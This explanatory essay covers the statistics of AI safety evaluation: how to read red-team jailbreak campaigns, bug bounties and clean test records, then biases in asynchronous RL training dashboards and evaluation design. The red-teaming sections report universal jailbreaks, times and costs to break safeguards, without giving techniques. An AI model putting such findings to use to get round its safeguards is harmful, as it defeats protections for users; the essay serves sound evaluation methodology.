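An evaluator who chooses items on purpose can correct for that choice if they set the selection probabilities. Red-teamers have no such probabilities, because they pick each attempt in the hope that it will make the system fail. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that when AISI tests a company's safeguards, its staff pose as attackers and try to extract answers that violate the company's policies. AISI calls such an attack a jailbreak, and one that works across a range of malicious requests a universal jailbreak.

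### A count of findings is not a failure rate

A benchmark run samples a model's behaviour, while a red team searches it for failures. Testers learn from each reply, return to weak spots, drop approaches that don't work and report what they find. If they find ten failures in 1,000 attempts, the 1% failure rate depends on their skill and patience as well as on the model, and a better team might have found 50.

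Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in a system that screens conversations with Claude models for harmful content. They made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, so the company gives the rate as 0.005 per thousand queries. This rate isn't the chance that an attacker's next query will succeed, because someone who already knows the vulnerability could do far better than one success in 198,000 tries, and someone who sends ordinary harmful requests might never succeed.

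The number of attempts also depends on who counts as a red-teamer. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), counts only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the programme for something else. This is sensible, but a more lenient classifier refuses fewer queries, so the same filter would exclude more of its users. Testing time can be uncertain too. In an earlier bug bounty, Anthropic offered outsiders money to break a prototype. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that they spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

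Developers who report near-zero results may be counting different things. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited several such results. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. A Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded, depending on the challenge. Neither count can be treated as a number of independent attempts.

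Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, found a similar problem in Anthropic's report on Claude 2. The testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and the model gave a harmful response to 4 of the prompts (1.2%). The share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful is unknown, though that figure would be closer to what users experience.

### Easy failures first, hard ones last

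Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts and begins with attacks that are already public. Of the first 100 attempts, 8 succeed. The other 900 require new ideas, and only 2 succeed, the last on attempt 960. A dashboard would show a failure rate of 8% after 100 attempts and 1% at the end, although the system never changed. If the eight early failures were minor and attempt 960 exposed a serious one, anyone who relied on the 100-attempt results would have overestimated how often the system fails and missed the failure that matters most.

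Public attacks may all fail against a well-defended system, so the early results show no successful attacks. AISI tested two systems, released six months apart, for biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a known attack, but needed more than 7 hours to develop a new one for the second. The second system would have passed a one-hour test. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so its results differ mainly in how long this took. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the same red team recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

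The category that testers start with also matters. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of AISI's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful requests. A report written after one hour could be alarming or reassuring, depending on which requests the testers tried first.

Davies calls the time to a successful attack a "pretty rough metric". Suppose every hour of effort had the same chance of success. A single success after 7 hours would then give a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 280 hours for the average time. If two systems were equally hard to break, the second would take at least four times as long as the first in one comparison out of five, and at least 40 times as long in one out of 41. AISI's fortyfold gap is therefore hard to explain by chance, but a fourfold gap would mean little.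 Real testers learn as they go, so these figures are only a guide.

#### A demo that was clean for five days

Late findings changed the conclusion of a public test in February 2025. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) first describes a bug bounty in which 183 people spent two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden queries with a single jailbreak, and none succeeded. Anthropic then opened an improved version of the system to the public for a week, with eight questions to get through.

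During the first five days of the demo, nobody passed all eight levels. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If the demo had been planned for five days, it would have ended with nobody passing all eight.

Attempts in the last two days were probably better than the earlier ones, because Anthropic had announced cash prizes on the third day and an automatic grader gave participants quick feedback that a real attacker wouldn't have. When attackers are improving, an early stretch without a successful attack is a poor guide to the rest of the campaign.

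### What a clean result rules out

When the attempts really are a random sample, a clean record limits the failure rate. If each of n independent attempts fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. With no failures in 300 attempts, the bound is 1%. Kaur applies the exact formula to the sizes of two public test sets and gets 0.57% for 520 attempts and 0.14% for 2,100.

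These bounds are still high for a system that will handle millions of requests. The table, based on Kaur's calculations, shows how often a system with a given true failure rate would produce a record with no failures.

| True failure rate | 520 attempts | 2,100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
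| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

The bound also covers only the kind of requests the evaluator sampled. Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the sets were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Safety claims usually concern attackers, but these queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how similar the sets are to real attackers' requests.

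#### Attempts that a tester chose

The 3/n rule doesn't hold for attempts chosen by a tester. A hundred failed attempts, each based on the reply to the last, may all be variations of one bad idea. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as a single trial. An independent repetition has to use a different tester or random seed and carry nothing over.

By this count, a team that ran three clean campaigns of 100 attempts each has n = 3 instead of 300. The exact upper bound on the chance that another campaign of the same kind would succeed is 63%.

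A clean campaign can still be much stronger evidence than a clean prompt. Suppose a red team's procedure would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean campaign is nine times as likely with an acceptable system as with an unsafe one, so it divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to do the same, if an unsafe system fails once in 1,000 attempts and an acceptable system fails once in 2,000.

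But if the procedure also breaks 85% of acceptable systems, one clean campaign cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Evaluators can measure part of this by trying the procedure on a model they know to be unsafe. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but almost never publish their testers' success rates against them.

Even if we generously treat the 4,720 hours of Anthropic's bounty as independent, equally productive attempts, the 3/n rule allows up to about one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours. At that rate, we might have expected as many as two in the public demo's roughly 3,700 hours. The bounty's clean result therefore didn't rule out what happened in the demo, which also had a different version of the system and different attackers.

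The same caution applies to comparisons of safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested four models under identical conditions to estimate what a reliable jailbreak would cost. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. This is good evidence that the two pairs differ, but it shows only that jailbreaking the second pair costs more than the testers spent. For agents, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives formal limits on the chance of completing a dangerous multi-step task within a set number of attempts, and warns that these limits depend on assumptions that audits don't test.

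### Forecasting from attempts that failed

Some failed attempts come much closer to succeeding than others, but a clean record doesn't show the difference. A query that gets a refusal might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 repeats. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

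If p is the elicitation probability of the worst query among n, the method assumes that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 elicits a harmful answer once in a million tries, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more drops of a third bring it to 6.1 for 10,000 queries and 4.1 for 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. So even if a test of 1,000 queries produced no harmful answers, the method could be used to predict that the worst query in 100,000 would elicit one about once in 60 tries.

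Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values. They tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Underestimates give false reassurance. Over a wider range of test sizes, the method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the values.

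The method requires the test queries and the later ones to come from the same distribution, and the attackers in these experiments did not adapt. It forecasts what a larger sample would contain, so its forecasts don't account for a tester who thinks of something new on the sixth day. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than the probability of a useful answer but is a different quantity.

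### The chance of finding a new kind of failure

Red teams can also plot how many different kinds of failure they have found against the number of attempts. When this discovery curve flattens, it looks as if few kinds remain. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of attempts. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 200 attempts, that chance is about 12/200, or 6%.

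This is because 12 of the 200 attempts, if moved to the end, would each reveal a kind of failure that the other 199 had missed. If the attempts are exchangeable, each was equally likely to come last, so one more attempt has roughly a 12 in 200 chance of revealing a new kind. Kinds seen twice or more don't count, because the team would still have found them if any one attempt were removed.

At 6%, the team can expect to need about 17 more attempts to find the next new kind, but the 6% is rough. *STADS* (2018), which applies methods for counting species to automated software testing, cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is below 1/n, where n is the number of attempts. With 200 attempts, this guarantees only a typical error below about 7 percentage points.

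The estimate assumes that the search strategy stays the same, and it covers only failures the testers could find. *STADS* compares this limit to a net that can't catch anything smaller than its mesh. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies the limit to security, where the estimated remaining risk covers only attackers with no more resources than the tester. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same estimate to analyze arbitrary facts, and its guarantee also assumes independent draws from one distribution.

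#### What adaptive testing does to the estimate

Red-teamers break the assumption of a fixed strategy in ways that can push the estimate up or down. If the team in the example repeats each of its 12 findings to confirm it, every kind of failure has appeared at least twice, so the estimate drops from 6% to zero even though the team has learned nothing about undiscovered failures. Leaving the repeats out of the count fixes this. If the testers instead avoid everything they have already found, each kind appears only once, and the estimate equals the number of findings per attempt, regardless of what is left to find.

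Learning also changes the chance the team is trying to estimate, because one discovery often leads to others. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) studied software-testing tools that build new inputs from promising earlier ones. With these tools, the chance of finding a particular error rises during the run, and estimates designed for a fixed strategy greatly underestimate the remaining risk.

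The estimate can also be too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2026) found that this happens in software testing when the things being counted depend on one another. A tester who waited for the usual estimate to fall below a set limit would test seven times as long as one who used the paper's corrected version. In the red-team example, the 12 kinds might come from three attempts that each exposed four related failures. Only three of the 200 attempts would then have revealed anything unique, so the chance that the next one does would be closer to 1.5%.

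A flat discovery curve may just mean the testers have run out of ideas. A second team, with the same budget and no knowledge of the first team's methods, can check this. If it quickly finds new kinds of failure, the curve was flat because of the first team's limits.

### Findings that await confirmation

Confirming that a reported failure is real can take days or weeks, so the number of confirmed findings is too low while testing is under way. Epidemiologists face the same problem when recent infections haven't yet reached the official count. They correct for it by dividing the number of reported cases by the share that usually arrives by this stage. This method, called nowcasting, works like the weighting of finished runs. If a red team has 30 confirmed findings and 40% of real findings are usually confirmed by now, the expected total is 30/0.4 = 75.

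It's better to do this separately for each week of submissions, because older ones have had more time. The same 30 findings might break down like this:

| Week of submission | Confirmed so far | Share usually confirmed by now | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80% | 25 |
| 2 | 8 | 32% | 25 |
| 3 | 2 | 8% | 25 |
| All | 30 | 40% | 75 |

The testers are probably finding failures as fast as ever, although the drop in confirmed counts from 20 to 2 makes it look as if they are running out of failures to find. But the estimate for the latest week is very uncertain, since one more confirmation would raise it from 25 to about 38.

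Even if the 40% is exactly right, chance gives the total a 95% range of roughly 54 to 96. The percentage may also be wrong. A true share of 30% would change the estimate to 100, and 50% would change it to 60. The percentage should come from earlier campaigns in which reviewers dealt with every submission, because counting only quick confirmations makes the process look faster than it is. Many new reports arriving at once can slow reviewers down and make the correction too small. If serious failures take longer to confirm, they need their own percentage.

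The worst-case bound for unfinished runs can be used to check the estimate, because the total can't exceed the confirmed findings plus those still under review. With 30 confirmed and 40 pending, an estimate of 75 must be too high. The correction also doesn't account for failures that nobody has found yet.

Readers can make such corrections only if a report includes more than the final count. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026), a paper on finding software vulnerabilities with AI, recommends listing raw candidates, submitted reports and accepted findings separately, along with the time spent on validation and the time to the first useful finding.

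Anthropic's demo shows how an interim statement can go out of date during review. On 9 February, The Decoder reported, Anthropic's Jan Leike announced that one participant had passed all eight levels but nobody had found a universal jailbreak. He put the effort at about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours. The 13 February results had almost the same totals, but included four successful participants and one universal jailbreak. Anthropic had spent part of the time in between confirming results, so the change may have come more from review than from further attacks.

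Reviewers also need to check some of the attempts that apparently failed. If they check only reported successes, they remove false alarms but never find successes that were missed, so the corrected count tends to be too low. Anthropic checked its automatic grader and found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome with a better grading process.

### Stopping when the results reassure

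Safety testers may stop sooner after good news than after bad news, or the reverse. Either habit biases the reported rate, as it does with benchmark scores, even if the attempts are a random sample.

Suppose a model fails on 1% of attempts. If the evaluator stops after 100 attempts when the model hasn't failed, and otherwise continues to 500, the average reported failure rate is 0.71%. If the evaluator instead stops at the first failure, or after 500 attempts without one, the average is about 4.7%.

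The 3/n bound is less fragile. An evaluator can check it after every attempt and stop at any time, as long as there have been no failures. If the true failure rate is 1%, the bound first falls below it after 299 attempts without a failure, and fewer than 5% of runs go that long without one, no matter how often the evaluator checks.

That protection disappears if the evaluator restarts the count after a failure. Suppose a developer must show 300 clean attempts in a row, and after each failure it patches the system and begins a new test. If the patches do nothing, a system with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing each test, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of five. A report that mentions only the last test would look the same as one for a system that passed on its first test, so readers need to know how many tests came before.

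For a red team, stopping when no new failures appear is more dangerous, because the hardest failures tend to come last. Doing so would have ended Anthropic's demo before the first success and AISI's seven-hour test before there was anything to report. A formal threshold doesn't help if the estimate behind it doesn't account for learning. Böhme and colleagues warn that an engineer who stops as soon as the standard estimate reaches an acceptable level might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to get there.

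Stopping at the first failure is less misleading if the only question is whether the system can fail, because one confirmed example settles that. But a system with fifty weaknesses then gets the same report as a system with one, and a developer who fixes the reported failure could easily assume it was the only one.

Setting the testing time in advance, and using all of it whatever the early results, avoids both habits. The testers can still report a serious failure immediately so the developer can start working on it. If the developer changes the system before the time is up, the findings so far apply to the old version, and the new one needs its own full test.

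## Training dashboards

Unlike a benchmark run, a training dashboard joins results from successive versions of a model into a single curve. The curve can move because the model has changed, because the mix of tasks behind each point has changed, or because slow results are still missing, though people usually assume the model has changed.

### Three reasons a reward curve moves

Suppose a model earns an average reward of 0.8 on short tasks and 0.4 on long ones. If 90% of the rollouts behind a point on the chart come from short tasks, the point shows

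0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76.

If the short share later falls to 50%, the chart shows 0.60, a drop of 0.16, even though the model is as good as before.

In general, let w be a task group's share of the rollouts behind a point, r the model's true average reward on that group, and b the error from results that are missing within the group. The chart shows

D = Σ w(r + b).

Between any two points on the curve, the change in D splits exactly into three parts:

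ΔD = Σ w̄Δr + Σ w̄Δb + Σ (r̄ + b̄)Δw,

where a bar means the average of the values at the two points. The first sum is the change in the model, the second is the change in missing results, and the third is the change in the mix.

Suppose the model improves from 0.80 to 0.85 on short tasks and from 0.40 to 0.50 on long ones, while the share of short tasks falls from 90% to 50% and no results are missing within either group. The curve falls from 0.76 to 0.675 even though the model improved on both groups. The improvement adds 0.065, but the change in mix subtracts 0.15.

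The opposite case is more dangerous, because few people investigate a rising curve. If the model gets worse by 0.05 on both kinds of task while the short share rises from 50% to 90%, the charted score still rises from 0.60 to 0.71. Engineers at Microsoft describe a related problem in their own training runs, where average reward rises while capabilities regress behind "healthy-looking dashboards". They attribute this to the learning signal coming from a shrinking fraction of the rollouts. Their charts are illustrative, so they don't show how large the effect was.

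Plotting each group separately, or averaging the groups with fixed weights, removes the effect of the mix of groups. Missing results can still cause errors, since slow failures can be missing within a group too.

### Why short rollouts fill the first batches

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the system generates a batch of rollouts, waits for the last one to finish, updates the model and starts again. Most of the hardware is idle for much of this time. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed logs in which the longest response at step 100 had 30,720 tokens and the average one had 3,536.

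Asynchronous reinforcement learning avoids the wait:

1. Many copies of the current model work on different tasks at the same time.
2. When a rollout finishes, the system scores it, puts it in a buffer and starts another.
3. As soon as the buffer holds enough rollouts for a batch, the trainer takes them and updates the model.
4. New rollouts use the updated model, while unfinished ones continue with the old version or switch partway through.

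In *Part II*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare this to a producer and a consumer working in parallel. Their system limits how many updates the trained model can be ahead of the version that started a rollout. On agent tasks, it ran up to 2.72 times as fast as synchronous training.

The trainer now receives rollouts in completion order. Suppose the model doesn't change, and half the tasks are short, taking 1 minute on average, while the other half are long and take 9. Durations are exponentially distributed, as in the earlier agent example, and a random new task replaces each one that finishes.

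| Minutes since start | Short share of rollouts now finishing | Average reward shown |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | 90% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 56% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.60 |

The share of short rollouts settles at 50% because long rollouts eventually finish as often as they start, so the bias is temporary as long as the system keeps every rollout. But when agents work for hours, the trainer can make many updates before the mix settles, and the bias returns whenever the run restarts with an empty buffer.

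The charted average rollout length would rise over the same ten minutes. This is easy to misread as progress because longer responses often accompany real improvements in reasoning, as *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes. Here, learning causes neither the rise in length nor the fall in reward.

### How the bias gets into the model

The bias in a benchmark score disappears once the slow results arrive, but in training, the model has already learned from the quick results by then. If short tasks make up 90% of a batch instead of 50%, they influence the update far more than the team intended, and the updated model then produces the next rollouts.

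Missing attempts can also distort the lesson from a single task. GRPO, a common training method, makes several attempts at each task and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.5, so each success counts as +0.5 and each failure as −0.5. If the system uses only the first five to finish, and these are the four successes and one failure, the average is 0.8. Each success now counts as +0.2 and the failure as −0.8. (GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which this example leaves out.)

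Waiting for the whole group avoids this, but then each group arrives only when its slowest member finishes. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one attempt per task and a second model that predicts the expected reward. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) also uses one attempt per task, but compares rewards across tasks. Both methods can train on each attempt as soon as it finishes, so the start-up bias in the mix of tasks remains.

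Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of a permanent arrival-order bias. In one test on logic puzzles, they started more tasks than they needed and trained only on the first responses to finish. The model's score on separate validation puzzles stalled below 1, while their full method and ordinary training both reached about 2.

Training data can also be unrepresentative in a repeating cycle. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this in systems that run many simulations at once. If all the simulations restart together and each batch covers only a short stretch of them, one batch contains mostly beginnings and a later one mostly endings. The paper also cites evidence of a "primacy bias", in which early experience disproportionately influences training, so a few unrepresentative batches at the start may have more effect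 than the same number later.

### Holding back the quick rollouts

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, explains that short sequences dominate the first training batches because they finish first. DeepSeek uses two methods to counter this.

DeepSeek's first countermeasure limits how many rollouts from each dataset can run at once. In the example above, 100 slots for short tasks and 900 for long ones would each return about 100 results a minute, so the batches would be evenly split. But the limits can't balance long and short rollouts within a dataset or make a long rollout finish before its minimum time. The second countermeasure discards some of the short rollouts that return early. At the start of the example, restoring an even split would require discarding eight of every nine short rollouts, or 80% of all finished rollouts.

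DeepSeek doesn't report how large the bias was, but it does report that the training metrics oscillated severely when the system added a whole batch of new tasks after each training step. A likely reason is that each new batch repeated the start-up phase, with its short rollouts arriving first. DeepSeek now starts new tasks as individual rollouts finish.

Another approach is to wait before the first update. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model for Korean-language agents, warns that the start-up bias could teach a model false links between response length and reward. Its system first generates several batches' worth of rollouts so that the long ones have time to finish. It then sorts the buffer by length and draws each training batch from across the range. The wait is essential because sampling this way can't supply long rollouts that the buffer lacks.

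MiniMax's *Forge*, a training system for agents, limits how far the trainer can depart from launch order. MiniMax found that using rollouts in the order they finished put short, easy tasks first and clusters of hard ones later, which destabilized training. With 1,000 tasks in the queue and a window of 300, the trainer can use any finished rollout among the first 300, but it can't use number 301 until it has used number 1. A rollout can therefore be used before at most 299 earlier ones.

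A window of one task would give strict launch order, and a window of 1,000 would give completion order. The first batch can still be mostly quick rollouts from the window, but the trainer can't keep skipping the slow ones.

### Letting the slow rollouts arrive later

Other systems let slow rollouts finish late without losing them. DORA, which Hu and colleagues developed at the Chinese company Meituan, starts more rollouts than a batch needs and updates the model once enough have finished. The rest continue on the version of the model that started them and join later batches. In the main tests, rollouts could be at most three updates old, and DORA waited for every rollout from the oldest permitted version before moving on. Over 100 steps, its reward curve stayed close to that of synchronous training.

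*APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts 512 rollouts, stops when 256 have finished, and saves the rest to resume first in the next step. If we apply this to the example of short and long tasks and treat each rollout separately, the first batch would be about 82% short tasks and show a reward of 0.73 instead of 0.60. The long rollouts would then pull later points down. In the paper's tests, saved text made up about 40% of the tokens in the next step.

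This didn't appear to harm the models. Across 12 comparisons with ordinary training, final accuracy averaged 2.1 points higher with APRIL. Most of that came from two comparisons with gains of 8.2 and 12.8 points, and the other ten averaged about 0.4. These results are better evidence that late arrival is harmless in this setup than that it helps.

DORA generates each rollout with one version of the model, so a team could plot the rollout's reward against that version and treat the last few points as provisional. With APRIL, one version may generate the beginning of a rollout and another the end, so the reward can't be attributed to a single version.

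#### Sorting by length on purpose

Zhang and colleagues' method deliberately trains on short responses first. It loads a group of tasks, uses the responses roughly from shortest to longest, and loads new tasks only after it has used the whole group. Scores tend to fall within a group as the responses get longer, then jump when the next group begins. The dashboard would show a sawtooth caused by the schedule. Averaging over complete groups would remove most of it.

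After 600 updates on mathematics problems, the strictest version of this method scored 23.3% on the AIME 2024 competition, compared with 19.7% for ordinary training. On the easier GSM8K benchmark, it scored 92.0%, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training. Larger groups made the method worse. If the group were unlimited, the trainer would receive only short responses and the model would fail to improve, much as it did in the test that never used slow responses.

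Sorting an entire dataset by length affects other charts too. Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning*, predicted the length of each response and measured how much the total length varied from one stretch of the queue to the next. Relative to the average, the variation was 10% in the original order, 40% after sorting by length, and 7% when they balanced long and short tasks. Training steps in the sorted run also tended to become slower over time, which an engineer could easily mistake for a hardware fault or a model becoming more verbose.

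### A mix effect in real training logs

In Hu and colleagues' logs, the mix of problems changed the pass rate. The pass rate was 58.9% for rollouts whose model version was still current and 55.6% for those whose version was one update old. The late arrivals also contained more hard problems, so the gap alone doesn't show that older versions produce worse rollouts.

| Difficulty | Pass rate, current version | Pass rate, one update old | Share of current group | Share of older group |
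|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10.9% | 11.3% | 19.5% | 21.3% |
| Medium | 34.4% | 34.4% | 15.2% | 18.5% |
| Medium-easy | 60.7% | 60.1% | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Easy | 86.6% | 86.6% | 46.0% | 40.3% |

The mix accounts for about 3.2 of the 3.3 points, according to the formula from the start of this section. Hu and colleagues explain that harder problems need longer responses, which are more likely to finish after an update. The median response was 1,495 tokens in the older group and 1,015 in the current one.

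The table is weaker evidence than it looks because its difficulty levels appear to come from the same pass rates it compares. If older versions really did worse, some problems would move into a harder row, and the averages within each row would barely change. An earlier model's pass rates would measure difficulty more fairly.

The speed of learning is more convincing evidence. The pass rate on fresh rollouts rose by only about 0.11 points per update, so a model one update old should be about 0.11 points worse, which is far too little to explain a gap of 3.3 points.

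Dropping slow rollouts would also discard many of the tasks that GRPO learns most from. GRPO learns from differences within a group, so it learns most from tasks that the model gets right about half the time. In the logs, those tasks had longer responses than the easy ones.

### What smoothing hides

Reward curves are noisy, so dashboards often show an exponential moving average. At each step t, the program combines the previous average m with the new value x:

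mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)xₜ.

The decay β is a number between 0 and 1. When β is 0.99, each new value gets a weight of 1%, and this weight shrinks by 1% at every later step.

If the average starts at zero, it is too low at first. With a constant reward of 0.60, it shows 0.06 after 10 steps and 0.38 after 100, so the model seems to be learning quickly when nothing is happening. The correction is to divide by the total weight so far:

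corrected average = mₜ / (1 − βᵗ).

This gives 0.60 from the first step. Some programs instead start the average at the first value. That also looks right when the reward is constant, but the first value still has 37% of the weight at step 100, compared with 0.6% under the correction.

The correction doesn't remove the lag. The average age of the values behind the curve approaches

β / (1 − β),

which is 99 steps at a decay of 0.99. If the reward rises steadily by 0.001 per step, the smoothed curve ends up about 0.1 too low. After a sudden change, it takes 69 steps to cover half the distance and about 300 to cover 95%. Two runs on the same chart need the same smoothing, or one can seem to lead only because its curve has less lag.

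Smoothing can also make a brief start-up bias look like a long decline in the model's performance. Suppose the first 20 batches have an average reward of 0.76 because they contain mostly short tasks, and every later batch averages 0.60. The raw curve drops abruptly after step 20, but the corrected average falls gradually, from 0.76 at step 20 to 0.65 at step 50 and 0.62 at step 100. An average initialized at the first value would still be 0.67 at step 100.

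An exponential moving average with a decay of 0.99 reduces independent noise to about 7% of its original size once it has run for long enough. It does not remove bias, so an unrepresentative curve becomes smoother and more convincing. Showing the raw points behind the average makes abrupt changes easier to spot.

### Training data in a meaningful order

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts. Some text is easier to predict, so the order of the data affects the loss curve.

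Suppose a model has a loss of 1.0 on computer code and 2.5 on ordinary prose. If the share of code in the training data rises from 20% to 40%, the reported loss falls from 2.2 to 1.9 even if the model learns nothing. A curriculum, which presents easy material before hard material, can instead make the loss rise when the hard material begins, even if the model is improving on both kinds.

Training on texts in random order prevents these drifts. If the team wants a particular order, it can regularly test the model on a fixed set of texts kept out of training, so that every point reflects the same mix of texts, and plot each type of text separately.

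Even this curve depends on when the team tests the model. A model that has just trained on a long stretch of code may be temporarily better at code and worse at prose. The test correctly measures the model at that moment, but it could poorly predict how the model will perform after training on the remaining data. Comparing two runs at the same point in the same data order removes the effects they share, though one run may still benefit more from the latest material.

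In asynchronous training, a change in the data appears gradually on the curve. DeepSeek sometimes changes the mix of datasets during the last stage of training, and short rollouts from the new mix may arrive while long ones from the old mix are still running. A vertical line on the chart at the moment of the change would be misleading, so it's better to label each rollout with the settings in use when it started.

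### Stopping a run on a partial curve

Teams often start several training runs with different settings and stop the ones that look weak. This saves computing time, but the early ranking may not last. Suppose run A has a reward of 0.70 − 0.40e^(−t/100) after t steps, and run B has 0.80 − 0.55e^(−t/300). Run A leads for about the first 500 steps, but run B then overtakes it and levels off near 0.80, compared with 0.70 for run A.

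| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 300 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Run A learns faster, but run B ends with a higher reward. A team that keeps only the run that is ahead at step 100 or 300 will choose the wrong one, even if it measures both rewards perfectly.

In Hou and colleagues' training runs, their single-attempt method and a modified version of GRPO performed about equally well at first, and a clear gap opened only after about 400 steps. The final scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition were 97.3% and 93.5%. Unmodified GRPO collapsed at around step 160, so a 150-step trial would have missed the failure. *FlashREINFORCE* similarly warns that "a short run cannot tell a working recipe from a failing one".

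Early gains may also reflect a different skill from later ones. In Zhang and colleagues' logic experiments, scores jumped during the first 25 steps as the models learned to use the required answer format. Their method outperformed ordinary training only from about step 80. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, several ordinary runs failed late, when responses suddenly grew to the maximum length and the reward fell.

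A team can use its past runs to check how often the ranking at a proposed cut-off matched the final one. But if the team always stopped runs that looked weak, its records contain no late recoveries, and early stopping will look safer than it is. Letting a random sample of weak-looking runs finish would show how often they recover.

#### Settings that are quick to test

An automated search for good settings can be biased even if every run finishes. Harada (2021), in *A Frequency-based Parent Selection for Reducing the Effect of Evaluation Time Bias*, studied evolutionary algorithms, which create new candidates by combining and altering earlier ones. The asynchronous version creates a new candidate whenever a test finishes, so candidates that are quick to test get more chances to produce successors, and the search can settle on a quick but inferior solution.

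Suppose one kind of setting takes an hour to test and another takes ten, with one machine for each kind. After ten hours, the search has ten results for the quick kind and one for the slow kind. Even if all the settings are equally good, the highest of the ten quick scores will probably beat the single slow score, because the top score among ten equally good candidates tends to be too high.

Harada's remedy counts how often the search has used each candidate to produce new ones. Each new candidate inherits the average of its parents' counts, and the search chooses future parents from the candidates with the lowest counts. In simulations where the slowest test took about 2,000 times as long as the quickest, this reduced the bias and was still faster than waiting for every test in each generation to finish.

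If the team wants the best model it can train in a week, speed may be a legitimate advantage, and the team should give every setting the same amount of computing time. If it wants the best model after a fixed number of steps, it should compare the runs at that step count, even if it has to wait for the slow ones.

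## Designing and checking an evaluation pipeline

An evaluator can prevent most of these errors by making a few decisions before the first item runs. These decisions take little work at that point, but they are hard to change fairly once somebody has seen results.

### Decisions to make before the run

The evaluator should first write down the target and the decision. For an agent, the target might be the share of 1,000 tasks that it solves in one attempt of at most 60 minutes. The decision might be whether to keep developing the agent, which the team will do only if it solves at least 45% of the tasks.

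How much of the run the team needs depends on the decision it is making. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) replayed finished evaluations in simulated orders to see how early a partial run could lead to the same conclusion about two agents as the full run. It allowed at most 5% wrong conclusions and 25% undecided comparisons. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-problem test of software repair, even 95% of the problems were too few to settle which agent scored higher. But 55% were enough to settle whether an agent led by more than 5 points, and 35% were enough for a lead of more than 10.

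The next step is to draw one random order from a recorded seed, before any results exist. Recording the seed lets other people reproduce the order and makes it harder to choose an order for its early score. If a team tried ten random orders and kept the one with the best score after 100 tasks, that score would be about 7 percentage points too high on average for an agent that solves 40% of the tasks.

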